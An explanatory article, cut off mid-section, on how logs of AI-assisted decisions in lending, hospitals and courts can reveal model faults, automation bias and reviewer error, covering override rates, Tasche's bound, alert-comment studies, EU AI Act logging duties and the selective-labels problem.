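# Using logged AI decisions to improve models: overrides, automation bias and customer dissatisfaction

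## What a decision log records and what can be read from it

Many organisations have an AI system propose a decision and ask a member of staff to confirm it. Banks do this for loans, hospitals for treatments and courts for bail. The software usually keeps a *decision log*, with one row per case recording the inputs, the system's output, the human response, the final decision and any later outcome. Because the log builds up during ordinary work, organisations can search it for the system's mistakes with little extra data collection, and they may be tempted to train the next version on it. Analysts mostly look for people accepting wrong outputs, people repeatedly overruling outputs, and customers complaining or giving up afterwards. How much they can learn about the model from these patterns depends first on which fields the log has.

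### One loan application

In an invented case, a self-employed electrician asks a European bank for a personal loan of €20,000 to buy a van. Version 4.2 of the bank's credit model estimates her probability of default at 14 per cent from her income, debts and payment history. The bank's cut-off is 10 per cent, so the *recommendation*, the output that the system proposes before a person accepts, changes or rejects it, is to decline. A loan officer is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the recommendation and can accept or override it. After six minutes, the officer offers €12,000 and types the reason, which is that the electrician has brought in a signed contract for a year's work. She complains two weeks later that €12,000 is not enough to buy the van. Eighteen months later, she has made every payment on time.

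| Field | The electrician's row | What the bank loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income, debts and payment history on that day | Any way to rerun the case |
| Model version | 4.2 | The means to tell a current fault from one in a retired model |
| Score | 14 per cent, against a cut-off of 10 | The difference between a near miss and a confident mistake |
| Recommendation | Decline | Anything to compare the final decision with |
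| What the reviewer saw | The score and the main factors behind it | The explanation, if the screen left out something important |
| Reviewer | Officer 27 | Any way to spot an officer who accepts everything |
| Time spent | Six minutes | A first hint that nobody read the file |
| Response | Modify | The count of disagreements |
| Final decision | Lend €12,000 | The direction and size of the disagreement |
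| Stated reason | Signed contract | A starting point for finding the cause |
| Complaint | Loan too small | The customer's side |
| Outcome | Eighteen months of payments | Most of the evidence on who was right |

The contract is an example of *private information*, something the reviewer knows about the case that the model's inputs do not contain. Only the reason field records it. If the officer had left that field blank, the decision would look arbitrary, or like a disagreement about risk.

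Published designs for decision logs have mostly the same fields. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes recording the inputs, the model's identity, its prediction and its confidence score. If someone intervenes, the log also records who did so, what they decided instead, why, and the time between the system's output and the human action. The final output field holds the decision after any override, so the model's prediction needs its own field. If software overwrites the recommendation with the officer's decision, it destroys the evidence that anyone disagreed. The log should also preserve the inputs as they were at the time, since the electrician's debts next year will differ from her debts today. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, stores a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the context so that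 an auditor can reconstruct the information the system had when it made the decision.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a log for a clinical system in which each row has seven entries: the patient's state; the recommendation; the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject); the action taken; the clinician's identity; the setting, including how the clinic earns its money; and a later outcome, such as blood pressure at 30 days.

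The most important entries to keep in a decision log are the action taken and the outcome. If a log records only "reject", a developer learns that the reviewer disliked the recommendation but not what the reviewer would have done instead. The loan officer might have wanted to lend the full sum, lend a smaller one, or ask for a guarantor. If the log also records the alternative, the row becomes a comparison showing that, in this state, this reviewer preferred lending €12,000 to refusing the loan. Singh and colleagues point out that developers already train language models on such comparisons.

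Without outcomes, a decision log records only preferences. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) illustrates this limit with data that pair the preliminary rating a scorecard gave each commercial loan with the final rating a manager assigned. The managers departed substantially from the scorecard, partly because of qualitative factors such as the quality of the borrower's management, and fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce their choices with more than 95 per cent accuracy. That figure measures agreement with the managers, so a model could reach it by copying their mistakes as well as their insights. The bank would need data on later defaults to tell the two apart.

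### Overrides, acceptances and the four cases

An *override* is a final decision that differs from the system's recommendation because a person changed or rejected it. The officer's €12,000 offer therefore counts, even though it is a compromise. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed recommendations that were overridden. A *consistent override* occurs when several reviewers independently override the same kind of recommendation in the same direction. If officers in a dozen branches keep overriding recommendations to lend to tradespeople with signed contracts, the bank has reason to suspect that its application form lacks a field for those contracts.

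*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, which lets its errors through. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced readers were also susceptible.

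A *dissatisfaction signal* is evidence in the log that the person served was unhappy. It may be stated, as in a complaint, or implied, as when a customer rephrases a question, leaves, or asks for a human. Such a signal may not be a reaction to the model's output. The electrician, for example, complained about the officer's figure, but the model would have given her nothing.

For any recommendation that a person reviews, there are four possible cases:

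| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | A sound decision goes through | The reviewer discards a good recommendation |
| **Model wrong** | The error goes through | The reviewer stops the error, and may or may not choose something better |

An *appropriate override* is one that an independent check, or the later outcome, shows to have been right. An officer who rightly rejects a bad recommendation can still lend the wrong amount, so stopping an error does not by itself make an override appropriate. An error that goes through does not always prove automation bias, because a reviewer can check thoroughly and still miss it.

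The log shows directly whether the reviewer accepted or overrode the model's recommendation, but determining whether the model was right requires outside evidence. A model with an override rate of 10 per cent could be nearly always right or wrong half the time. Acceptances are especially weak evidence. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training overrides because he has never started the drug on his own, and refers the patient to cardiology. Another early-career clinician accepts because she accepts 95 per cent of all recommendations. Counting each response equally gives two votes for the recommendation and one against, but only the internist's response is reliable evidence of whether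 the recommendation was good.

Outcomes are the obvious evidence from outside the log, but in lending they are available for only some decisions. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) distinguishes low-side overrides, in which the applicant gets better treatment than the algorithm proposed, from high-side overrides, in which the applicant gets worse treatment. If the model recommends a refusal and the officer lends anyway, repayments will eventually provide evidence about that override, but if the officer refuses the loan, whether against the model's recommendation or in line with it, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are seen for only some decisions.

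Even when the outcome is known, one row rarely shows whether the model was right. The electrician repaid €12,000 on time, but that is weak evidence of how she would have managed €20,000. Her repayment is also consistent with the model's score, since a 14 per cent chance of default means that 86 of every 100 such borrowers should repay. The recommendation to decline depended on the bank's cut-off as well as on the score. To find out whether the score was too high, the bank needs the repayment records of many similar borrowers.

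An organisation can collect two other kinds of evidence without waiting for outcomes. An *audit sample* is a set of cases drawn at random from the log, including accepted ones, which independent experts judge afresh. It covers the refusals that selective labels hide, but it takes expert time. The experts also see only what is in the file, so they too would miss a contract that the officer never scanned. A *seeded error* is a recommendation that the organisation knows is wrong and places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the organisation already knows the answer, seeding can measure how often the reviewer catches errors but not how often the model makes them.

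Most disputes about decision logs are about how to fill this gap. Some analysts treat an override as evidence against the model, and others treat it as evidence against the reviewer. Some won't use overrides until they are sorted by cause. Others worry more about a log with hardly any overrides, and some would start from the customer's reaction.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

Suppose the same bank lets its model decide every loan under €2,000 alone. The log rows for those decisions have no reviewer, review time or stated reason, and an override rate for them would be meaningless. The bank can still use complaints, appeals and outcomes. A successful appeal resembles an override because a person reviewed the case and changed the result, but the customer chose which case to reopen. Customers appeal against refusals but hardly ever against loans they should not have received, so the errors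 that appeals reveal are almost only wrongful refusals.

The line between reviewed and unreviewed decisions is not always clear. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS calls human decisions influenced in this way "quasi-automation", and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding on its own. Reviewers also need the authority to override a system. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not have overridden any result, however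 strongly they disagreed.

Recording one row per case works less well when several AI agents share a task. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log then captures the complete decision, so anyone reconstructing it must first join records from different agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the National Law Review, the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats credit assessment as a high-risk stand-alone use, so the electrician's bank will have legal duties concerning her row in the log. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

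Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The article sets detailed minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It names no fields for a credit model. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a compliance-gap tool, reads the Act as requiring a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags, but a log with all of these could still omit what the operator decided.

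Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits and can disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. The article therefore gives the loan officer the power to override, but it does not require the bank to log each override. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that logging is a separate duty from oversight, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule and still fail to show that oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* holds that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient under Article 12 wherever people and AI share the work. It proposes also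 recording the points at which a human checked the system and who owned the final decision. Such a log would be more useful for studying overrides, but the paper's account of what the law requires is an interpretation.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system in operation, and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for this kind of work. The electrician's repayment record took eighteen months, so a deployer that deleted its logs after six would lose the row before most of the outcome was known. Banks keep these logs with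 the documents that financial services law already requires, and meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring someone to search the data. It obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, throughout a system's lifetime. The stated aim is to check that the system still complies with the Act, not to improve the model. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

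Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Articles 12, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published and the rest were still in development. Article 72 belongs to a chapter that was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It can have little effect yet, because the postponed part contains both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements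 that providers must monitor against.

The amending articles, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page sets out, exempt most high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private bank that starts using its credit model before December 2027 can therefore remain exempt until it makes a significant design change, but it is unclear whether retraining the model on its officers' overrides would count as one.

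## The view that overrides show where the model fails

One override like the electrician's proves little, but if officers across the bank keep making the same correction for the same kind of customer, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks something it needs. Bank supervisors have reasoned this way for two decades, and so do hospital informatics teams, who maintain clinical software. Product engineers can treat repeated corrections much as they treat bug reports.

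Defenders of this view argue that a reviewer can know things the model doesn't, from reading a contract, taking a phone call or looking at the patient. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it often means giving a reason and sometimes getting a manager's approval, so people who override usually think they have good grounds. They can still be wrong because of moods, favouritism or gaps in their knowledge, but these errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out over many cases, unless the reviewers share a prejudice. A fault in the model gives every reviewer the same bad recommendation, which pushes their overrides in the same direction. Defenders therefore give the most weight to consistent overrides, and they start looking for a fault before outcomes are known.

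### What bank supervisors ask for

The 2006 version of Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital, contained this reasoning in paragraphs quoted by Tasche (2012) in *Bounds for rating override rates*. The Basel Committee observed that credit scoring models generally use only part of the available information, and it wanted enough human judgement to bring in the rest. Banks with model-based ratings must monitor cases in which people overrode the rating, excluded variables or altered inputs, and must identify the staff responsible for approving overrides. They must also "identify overrides and separately track their performance". A bank that measures only the performance of its final ratings cannot tell whether overrides make them more or less accurate.

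In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually cited as SR 11-7, makes the analysis of overrides part of ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and also published the full text (OCC, 2011). The agencies regarded cases where users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output as a sign that "the model is not performing as intended or has limitations". They expected banks to find out why staff had overridden the model and to track how those decisions turned out. A high override rate, or overriding that consistently improves performance, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

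The words "or has limitations" cover the electrician's case. Even if the credit model handled its inputs perfectly, the override exposed a limitation, the missing field for contracts. The agencies also treated a high override rate as a sign by itself. Better performance after overrides is stronger evidence, but a bank has to wait for outcomes to establish it.

The agencies warned that users are less likely to challenge an outcome that gives them an advantage. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) retains the warning. A loan officer with a lending target has reason to dispute refusals and to let over-generous approvals pass. The officer's overrides can still reveal faults, but mostly those that make the model too strict.

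The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes furthest. Under its *Input and Output Overrides*, a bank must not consider a model fit for purpose if staff frequently and materially override its inputs or outputs, and must recalibrate or replace it. The teams that develop and validate the model must work out whether its weaknesses caused the overrides, and the bank must report overrides up to board level. The central bank also tries to remove bad overrides before counting the rest against the model. Staff must document and justify each override, the risk management function must review those from the business lines before they take effect, and nobody may ignore an approved model because its results are commercially unwelcome.

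US banking agencies have since dropped overrides from their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and does not mention them, though it keeps a general remark that user feedback helps future development. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, so it covers a conventional credit model but not a chatbot that drafts loan decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The agencies attributed the revision to their experience,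 industry feedback and the wish to fit supervision to each bank's risks. They gave no argument against reading overrides as evidence, so the case made for it in 2011 still stands, but it no longer has official backing in the United States.

### An upper bound on the override rate

Neither the American agencies in 2011 nor the Emirati central bank specified what percentage of overrides counts as "high" or "frequent". Tasche, then at the UK Financial Services Authority, asked whether the critical rate would be closer to 10 or 40 per cent, and proposed calculating it from the model's accuracy.

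If experts corrected every wrong rating and left every right one alone, the override rate would equal the share of ratings that are wrong, which Tasche calls the *natural error rate*. Real experts cannot recognise every wrong rating, so they should override fewer. The natural error rate is therefore an upper bound on a healthy override rate.

To calculate it, Tasche sorts the model's grades into a "risky" and a "safe" group, and counts a rating as wrong if a "safe" borrower defaults within the year or a "risky" one survives. He uses two groups because a perfect rating system would have only two grades, one for borrowers who will default and one for those who will survive.

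Where the line between the groups falls depends on what each mistake costs. Lending to a defaulter costs more than turning away a good borrower, and Tasche sets the two costs in inverse proportion to how common each kind of borrower is. With those costs, the cheapest rule is to call a score risky whenever it is more likely among defaulters than among survivors.

Suppose now that the scores of defaulters and survivors each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread σ. The defaulters' average is μ_D and the survivors' higher average is μ_N. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, so the line goes there, and the same share of each group falls on the wrong side of it:

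ε = Φ(−(μ_N − μ_D) / 2σ)

Here ε is the natural error rate, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Because the error rate is the same in both groups, ε does not depend on how many borrowers default.

Banks usually measure how well a model separates the groups by its *accuracy ratio*, AR. This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The difference between two independent scores has a spread of √2σ, which gives:

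AR = 2Φ((μ_N − μ_D) / √2σ) − 1

Solving this for the gap between the averages and putting the result into the formula for ε yields Tasche's bound:

ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) / 2) / √2)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and converts a share into a point on the curve. The table shows the formula worked out for a weak, a middling and a fairly strong model.

| Accuracy ratio | (AR + 1) / 2 | Φ⁻¹ of that | Divided by √2 | Bound on the override rate |
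|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.674 | 0.477 | 0.317 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.036 | 0.733 | 0.232 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.282 | 0.906 | 0.182 |

A better model should need fewer overrides. The bell curves are a simplification, so Tasche also calculated the bound for an example with 17 separate grades. At an accuracy ratio of 0.7, the bound was 0.206 when 1 per cent of borrowers default and 0.260 when 10 per cent do. He suggests using the simple formula as a rule of thumb.

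The bound is loose. For 1,000 borrowers of whom 50 will default, and a model with an accuracy ratio of 0.7, the formula counts 232 ratings as wrong. About 220 of those are for borrowers rated "risky" who did not default. Most of these ratings were not mistakes an officer could have spotted, since borrowers with a raised chance of default still usually repay. Tasche accepts that experts should move only borrowers whom the model has very clearly misclassified. An override rate well below the bound may therefore still be much too high.

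Suppose the bank's model has a reported accuracy ratio of 0.7, and officers override 30 per cent of its ratings, which is above the bound of 23.2 per cent. The officers may have changed many ratings that were right, or the model may be weaker than the bank believed, leaving more to correct. If its true accuracy ratio were 0.5, the bound would be 31.7 per cent and the officers would be within it. The override rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts changed ratings whether or not the changes were correct. Tasche concludes that exceeding the bound reveals a fault in the rating process as a whole, which includes both the model and the experts.

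Finding out whether the model or the experts are at fault takes more data. With enough defaults, the bank can compute the accuracy ratio twice, once for the ratings the model proposed and once for the final ratings. If the final ratings are significantly worse at separating borrowers who default from those who don't, the overrides are making the ratings less accurate. Where defaults are rare, Tasche suggests interviewing the experts to confirm that their overrides were justified. If a large majority of the overrides are upgrades, the model may be overstating risk. Tasche accepts that the experts may be wrong, and cites a 2012 study by Brown and others in which loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not have made credit assessments more accurate.

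### Searching the log for faults

Even an override rate within the bound can hide one kind of case that goes wrong nearly every time. Analysts therefore split the log into segments and compute the rate for each. In an invented year at the electrician's bank, officers review 20,000 recommendations and override 10 per cent of them. An analyst divides the cases into 200 segments by occupation, loan type and region. Three of them look like this:

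| Segment | Reviewed | Overridden | Override rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 10 per cent | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradespeople, van loans | 60 | 18 | 30% | About 1 in 70,000 | 21% |
| Dentists, equipment loans | 5 | 2 | 40% | About 1 in 12 | 13% |
| Salaried staff, car loans | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | About 1 in 500 | 12% |

The dentists have the highest override rate, but it is also the rate with the weakest evidence behind it. Among 200 segments of that size, about 16 would show two or more overrides by chance. The adjusted rate reduces this risk by adding 50 imaginary cases to each segment, overridden at the bank-wide rate of 10 per cent. This brings the dentists' rate most of the way back to the average and barely changes the rate for car loans. The figure of 50 is a choice, which a careful analyst would make by estimating how much segments really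 differ.

Checking many segments also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold of 1 in 20, about ten of the 200 segments would stand out even if officers overrode at the same rate everywhere. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of segments, which lowers it to 1 in 4,000, and only the tradespeople meet it. Analysts who just want a list of leads may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false leads on the list.

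These odds count every override as separate evidence. If one officer made all 18 of the tradespeople's overrides, the bank has only one person's opinion. The analyst therefore counts the reviewers and compares each one's override rate for tradespeople with their rate for other applicants, so that officers who override everything do not create a false pattern. If nine of twelve officers override the model unusually often for tradespeople, and always towards lending, the model is probably too strict with them, but if half of the officers lend more and half lend less, the cases may be hard. Agreement between branches is stronger evidence than agreement within one, because a manager may have told everyone there what to do.

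Hospitals have screened their logs on a much larger scale, though mostly for alerts that follow fixed rules rather than for predictive models. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different hospital alerts that interrupted clinicians' work at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. It counted an alert as overridden if the clinician did not accept or acknowledge it. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95 per cent of the time, and the rest about 75 per cent of the time.

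The team ranked the alerts by total overrides, then narrowed the data by site, type of user and department. A panel of more than thirty experts reviewed the eight worst alerts whose numbers were stable. The panel blamed bad design for three of them and overlapping work for one. For instance, a reminder to verify a patient's home medications reached physicians who had opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part, and clinicians overrode it 99 per cent of the time. The other four existed largely to satisfy regulations or documentation requirements. The overrides did lead the team to alerts that were not working well, but the problem was usually that they reached the wrong person or came at the wrong time, and seldom the medical advice itself.

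A sudden change in the override rate is easier to investigate than a rate that has always been high, because it has a date. The analyst plots the rate by week and marks each software update. If overrides jump when the bank installs version 4.2 of its model, the analyst can rerun the same applications through version 4.1, provided the bank logged the inputs. If the old version's recommendations match the officers' decisions, the update is the likely cause. If both versions give the same recommendations and the officers reject them, something has probably changed outside the model.

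Updates are a good place to look for faults. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) found that hospital alerts often break after software upgrades or changes to codes and data fields, and that the faults often last for long periods. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai et al., 2018) classified such faults and found the same patterns across hospitals and record systems. The 2016 study also found that faults are particularly hard to detect when they stop an alert from appearing. The override log can't reveal these faults because there is no alert to override.

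The date of a jump in overrides does not establish its cause, as one of Mayo's eleven alerts shows. The alert tells staff when a patient's isolation precautions do not match the infection. It was built for infection-control administrators and later extended to nurses and other clinicians. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, but a technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. Interviews turned up a different explanation: Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, and nurses at the site, many of them new, felt that this surveillance was outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators alone. Without the jump in overrides, the problem might not have been investigated.

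### What reviewers write when they override

Analysts can use the rates and dates of overrides to decide where to look, and the reviewers' stated reasons may then explain what went wrong. Many systems let reviewers choose a reason from a menu. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 283 of those overrides they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", in 188 they said they would review the chart, and in 179 they wanted to discuss it with the patient. In only 11 did they want a different dose. In nearly nine in ten overrides, then, clinicians gave a reason to wait rather than an objection to the treatment. A designer might make the alert wait for a second high reading. In some of the 98 free-text comments, clinicians did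 disagree with the recommendation, so the menu did not capture everything.

Free-text comments can reveal faults that nobody anticipated when writing the menu of override reasons. The method began by accident at Partners HealthCare in Boston, when a student reviewing overrides noticed some odd comments. Reading such comments led to the discovery of five malfunctions, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether comments could be used to find broken alert rules systematically. They compared several ways of ranking the rules for inspection. One used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learns from labelled examples which comments are likely to report a fault. Another used a simpler test for irritated, or "cranky", comments, and a third ranked the rules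 by how often people had commented on them.

*Identifying Broken Clinical Decision Support Alerts Using Natural Language Processing*, a summary of the study by the software vendor Extract Systems, reports that 62 of the 120 rules investigated were broken and another 13 could be improved. Together these made up 26.6 per cent of all the rules in the record system. The classifier was best at bringing broken rules to the top of the list, and the cranky-comment test also did well with less work. Ranking rules by the number of comments did worse than ordering them at random.

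That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to find faulty alerts by counting comments. People may comment often on an alert that works well, because they use the box to document the patient's care. The evidence of a fault was in the content of the comments. Given one important comment and one unimportant one, the classifier would rank the important one higher only about 74 per cent of the time.

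*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center have since made reading the comments routine. Between January 2019 and June 2022, staff at the two systems left 623,270 override comments on about 47 million alert firings. Software collects the previous day's comments each night, and the informatics teams read them every working day, often checking the patient's chart to see what happened.

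In one case, an alert warned anaesthetists that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A clinician overrode it and wrote that the patient had already had one. The team found that the patient had received carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After they added it, the alert fired 97 per cent less often. A single comment was enough to fix the alert because the team could check it against the patient's record and trace it to a specific gap.

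The two systems also let staff click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and add a comment, and this feedback came faster. One site accidentally released a version of a rare drug interaction alert that fired for every adult patient. Staff began clicking the frowning face within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

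Such cases are the best evidence for this view, but Rubins and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Their random sample of 200 comments from both channels was more mixed. About 19 per cent reported that an alert had fired inappropriately and 14 per cent that it had reached the wrong person, while 22 per cent only described an exception for one patient. The study also left out predictive models, for which the hospitals had not yet built a similar way to collect feedback. Those models can be harder to fix. An engineer can add carvedilol to a list in an afternoon, but a credit model that undervalues tradespeople may need new data and retraining, and the change may affect every other borrower.

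Reading every comment takes time, but language models can do much of the reading. Vanderbilt's staff wrote 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, took 3,919 comments on eight alerts and had GPT-4 summarise the reasons for each alert. Two physicians independently did the same. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7, and about the same for clarity and accuracy. It scored 4.0 against 3.9 for usefulness, a difference that the abstract reports as significant but that missed the study's own threshold. The raters found no invented content. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so cost and reading time should no longer be much of an obstacle.

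Deciding how to repair an alert proved harder. In an earlier study, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), Liu, Wright and colleagues gave ChatGPT the logic of seven alerts, without any override comments, and asked for improvements. Five experts rated its 36 suggestions alongside 29 from clinicians. ChatGPT produced nine of the twenty best, but on average the experts rated its suggestions less useful (2.7 against 3.5) and were less willing to accept them unedited. One of ChatGPT's suggestions named a drug that does not exist. The model was an early one, and neither study measured whether the alerts worked better after a repair.

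An obvious objection is that all of this depends on people giving reasons, and they mostly don't. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports the worst figures, from two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians there overrode 4.23 million medication alerts, 95.2 per cent of the total. The recorded reason was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 per cent of the overrides and "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43.3 per cent. Only 13,461 overrides had free text, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Two reviewers still judged 79.5 per cent of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, so the missing reasons did not mean that the decisions were bad.

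The Riyadh figures show that stated reasons are not reliable labels for individual cases. They matter less when searching for faults, which takes only a few informative comments that someone can check. In the two American systems, staff commented on no more than 2 per cent of alert firings. The Riyadh results were also partly due to the menu, because most of its options named who had approved or reviewed the override and hardly any named a cause. A bank could do better by offering choices such as "customer supplied a document the form does not ask for", which would have fitted the electrician's case and taken one click.

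The software fills in the other fields automatically, and these can reveal a fault even when nobody gives a reason. Duplicate-drug warnings made up almost 80 per cent of the alerts in Riyadh, and physicians overrode 94.7 per cent of them. Alsaidan and colleagues describe a possible cause of such warnings. No single tablet contains nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, so a physician who wants that dose has to order tablets of different strengths, which the software can wrongly flag as duplicates. An analyst could find that fault from the alert type, the override rate and the orders.

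## The view that overrides show where people fail

The hospital teams could check an override against the patient's chart before they changed an alert. A developer who retrains a credit model on thousands of overrides treats them all as corrections and checks hardly any. Economists who have compared overrides with later outcomes mostly find that the overrides made decisions worse. They think a model that learns to agree with its reviewers will learn their mistakes, and that an organisation may do better to limit overrides than to copy them.

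These economists accept that reviewers sometimes have private information, but point out that reviewers also give weight to vivid details that predict little, react to the last bad case, and treat similar people differently from one day to the next. Measuring whether the information outweighs the errors is hard because an override changes which outcomes anyone can see.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

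A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The main worry is misconduct, defined here as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of that risk. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 people. The algorithm would also have released 800, but not all the same people.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
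|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm would release** | 700 people, of whom 90 commit misconduct | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| **Algorithm would detain** | 100 people, of whom 30 commit misconduct | 100 people, outcome unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 120 committed misconduct, or 15 per cent. The rate under the algorithm depends on the 100 people whom it would have released but the judge detained. It would be about 11 per cent if none of them committed misconduct and about 24 per cent if all of them did. The judge's overrides did harm if fewer than 30 of those 100 would have committed misconduct, but the records don't show how many would have, because they were in jail.

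The judge may have detained those 100 people for a good reason that the algorithm did not take into account, such as a threat to a witness. An analyst who assumes that they would have behaved like the 700 people whom both the judge and the algorithm favoured releasing also assumes that the judge had no useful private information. Treating the two groups as alike gives the algorithm a rate of about 13 per cent and makes the judge look worse.

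In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls from consulting on small loans that lenders have the same problem with the loans they refuse.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges who receive similar cases differ in how many people they release, and researchers can use that difference to partly get around the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that starts with the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge also gets 1,000 cases but releases 900 people, of whom 140 commit misconduct. The researcher sorts the 900 by the algorithm's risk score and removes the riskiest 100, leaving 800, the same number the stricter judge released. If 45 of the 100 committed misconduct, then 95 of the remaining 800 did, a rate of about 12 per cent compared with the stricter judge's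 15 per cent. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 800.

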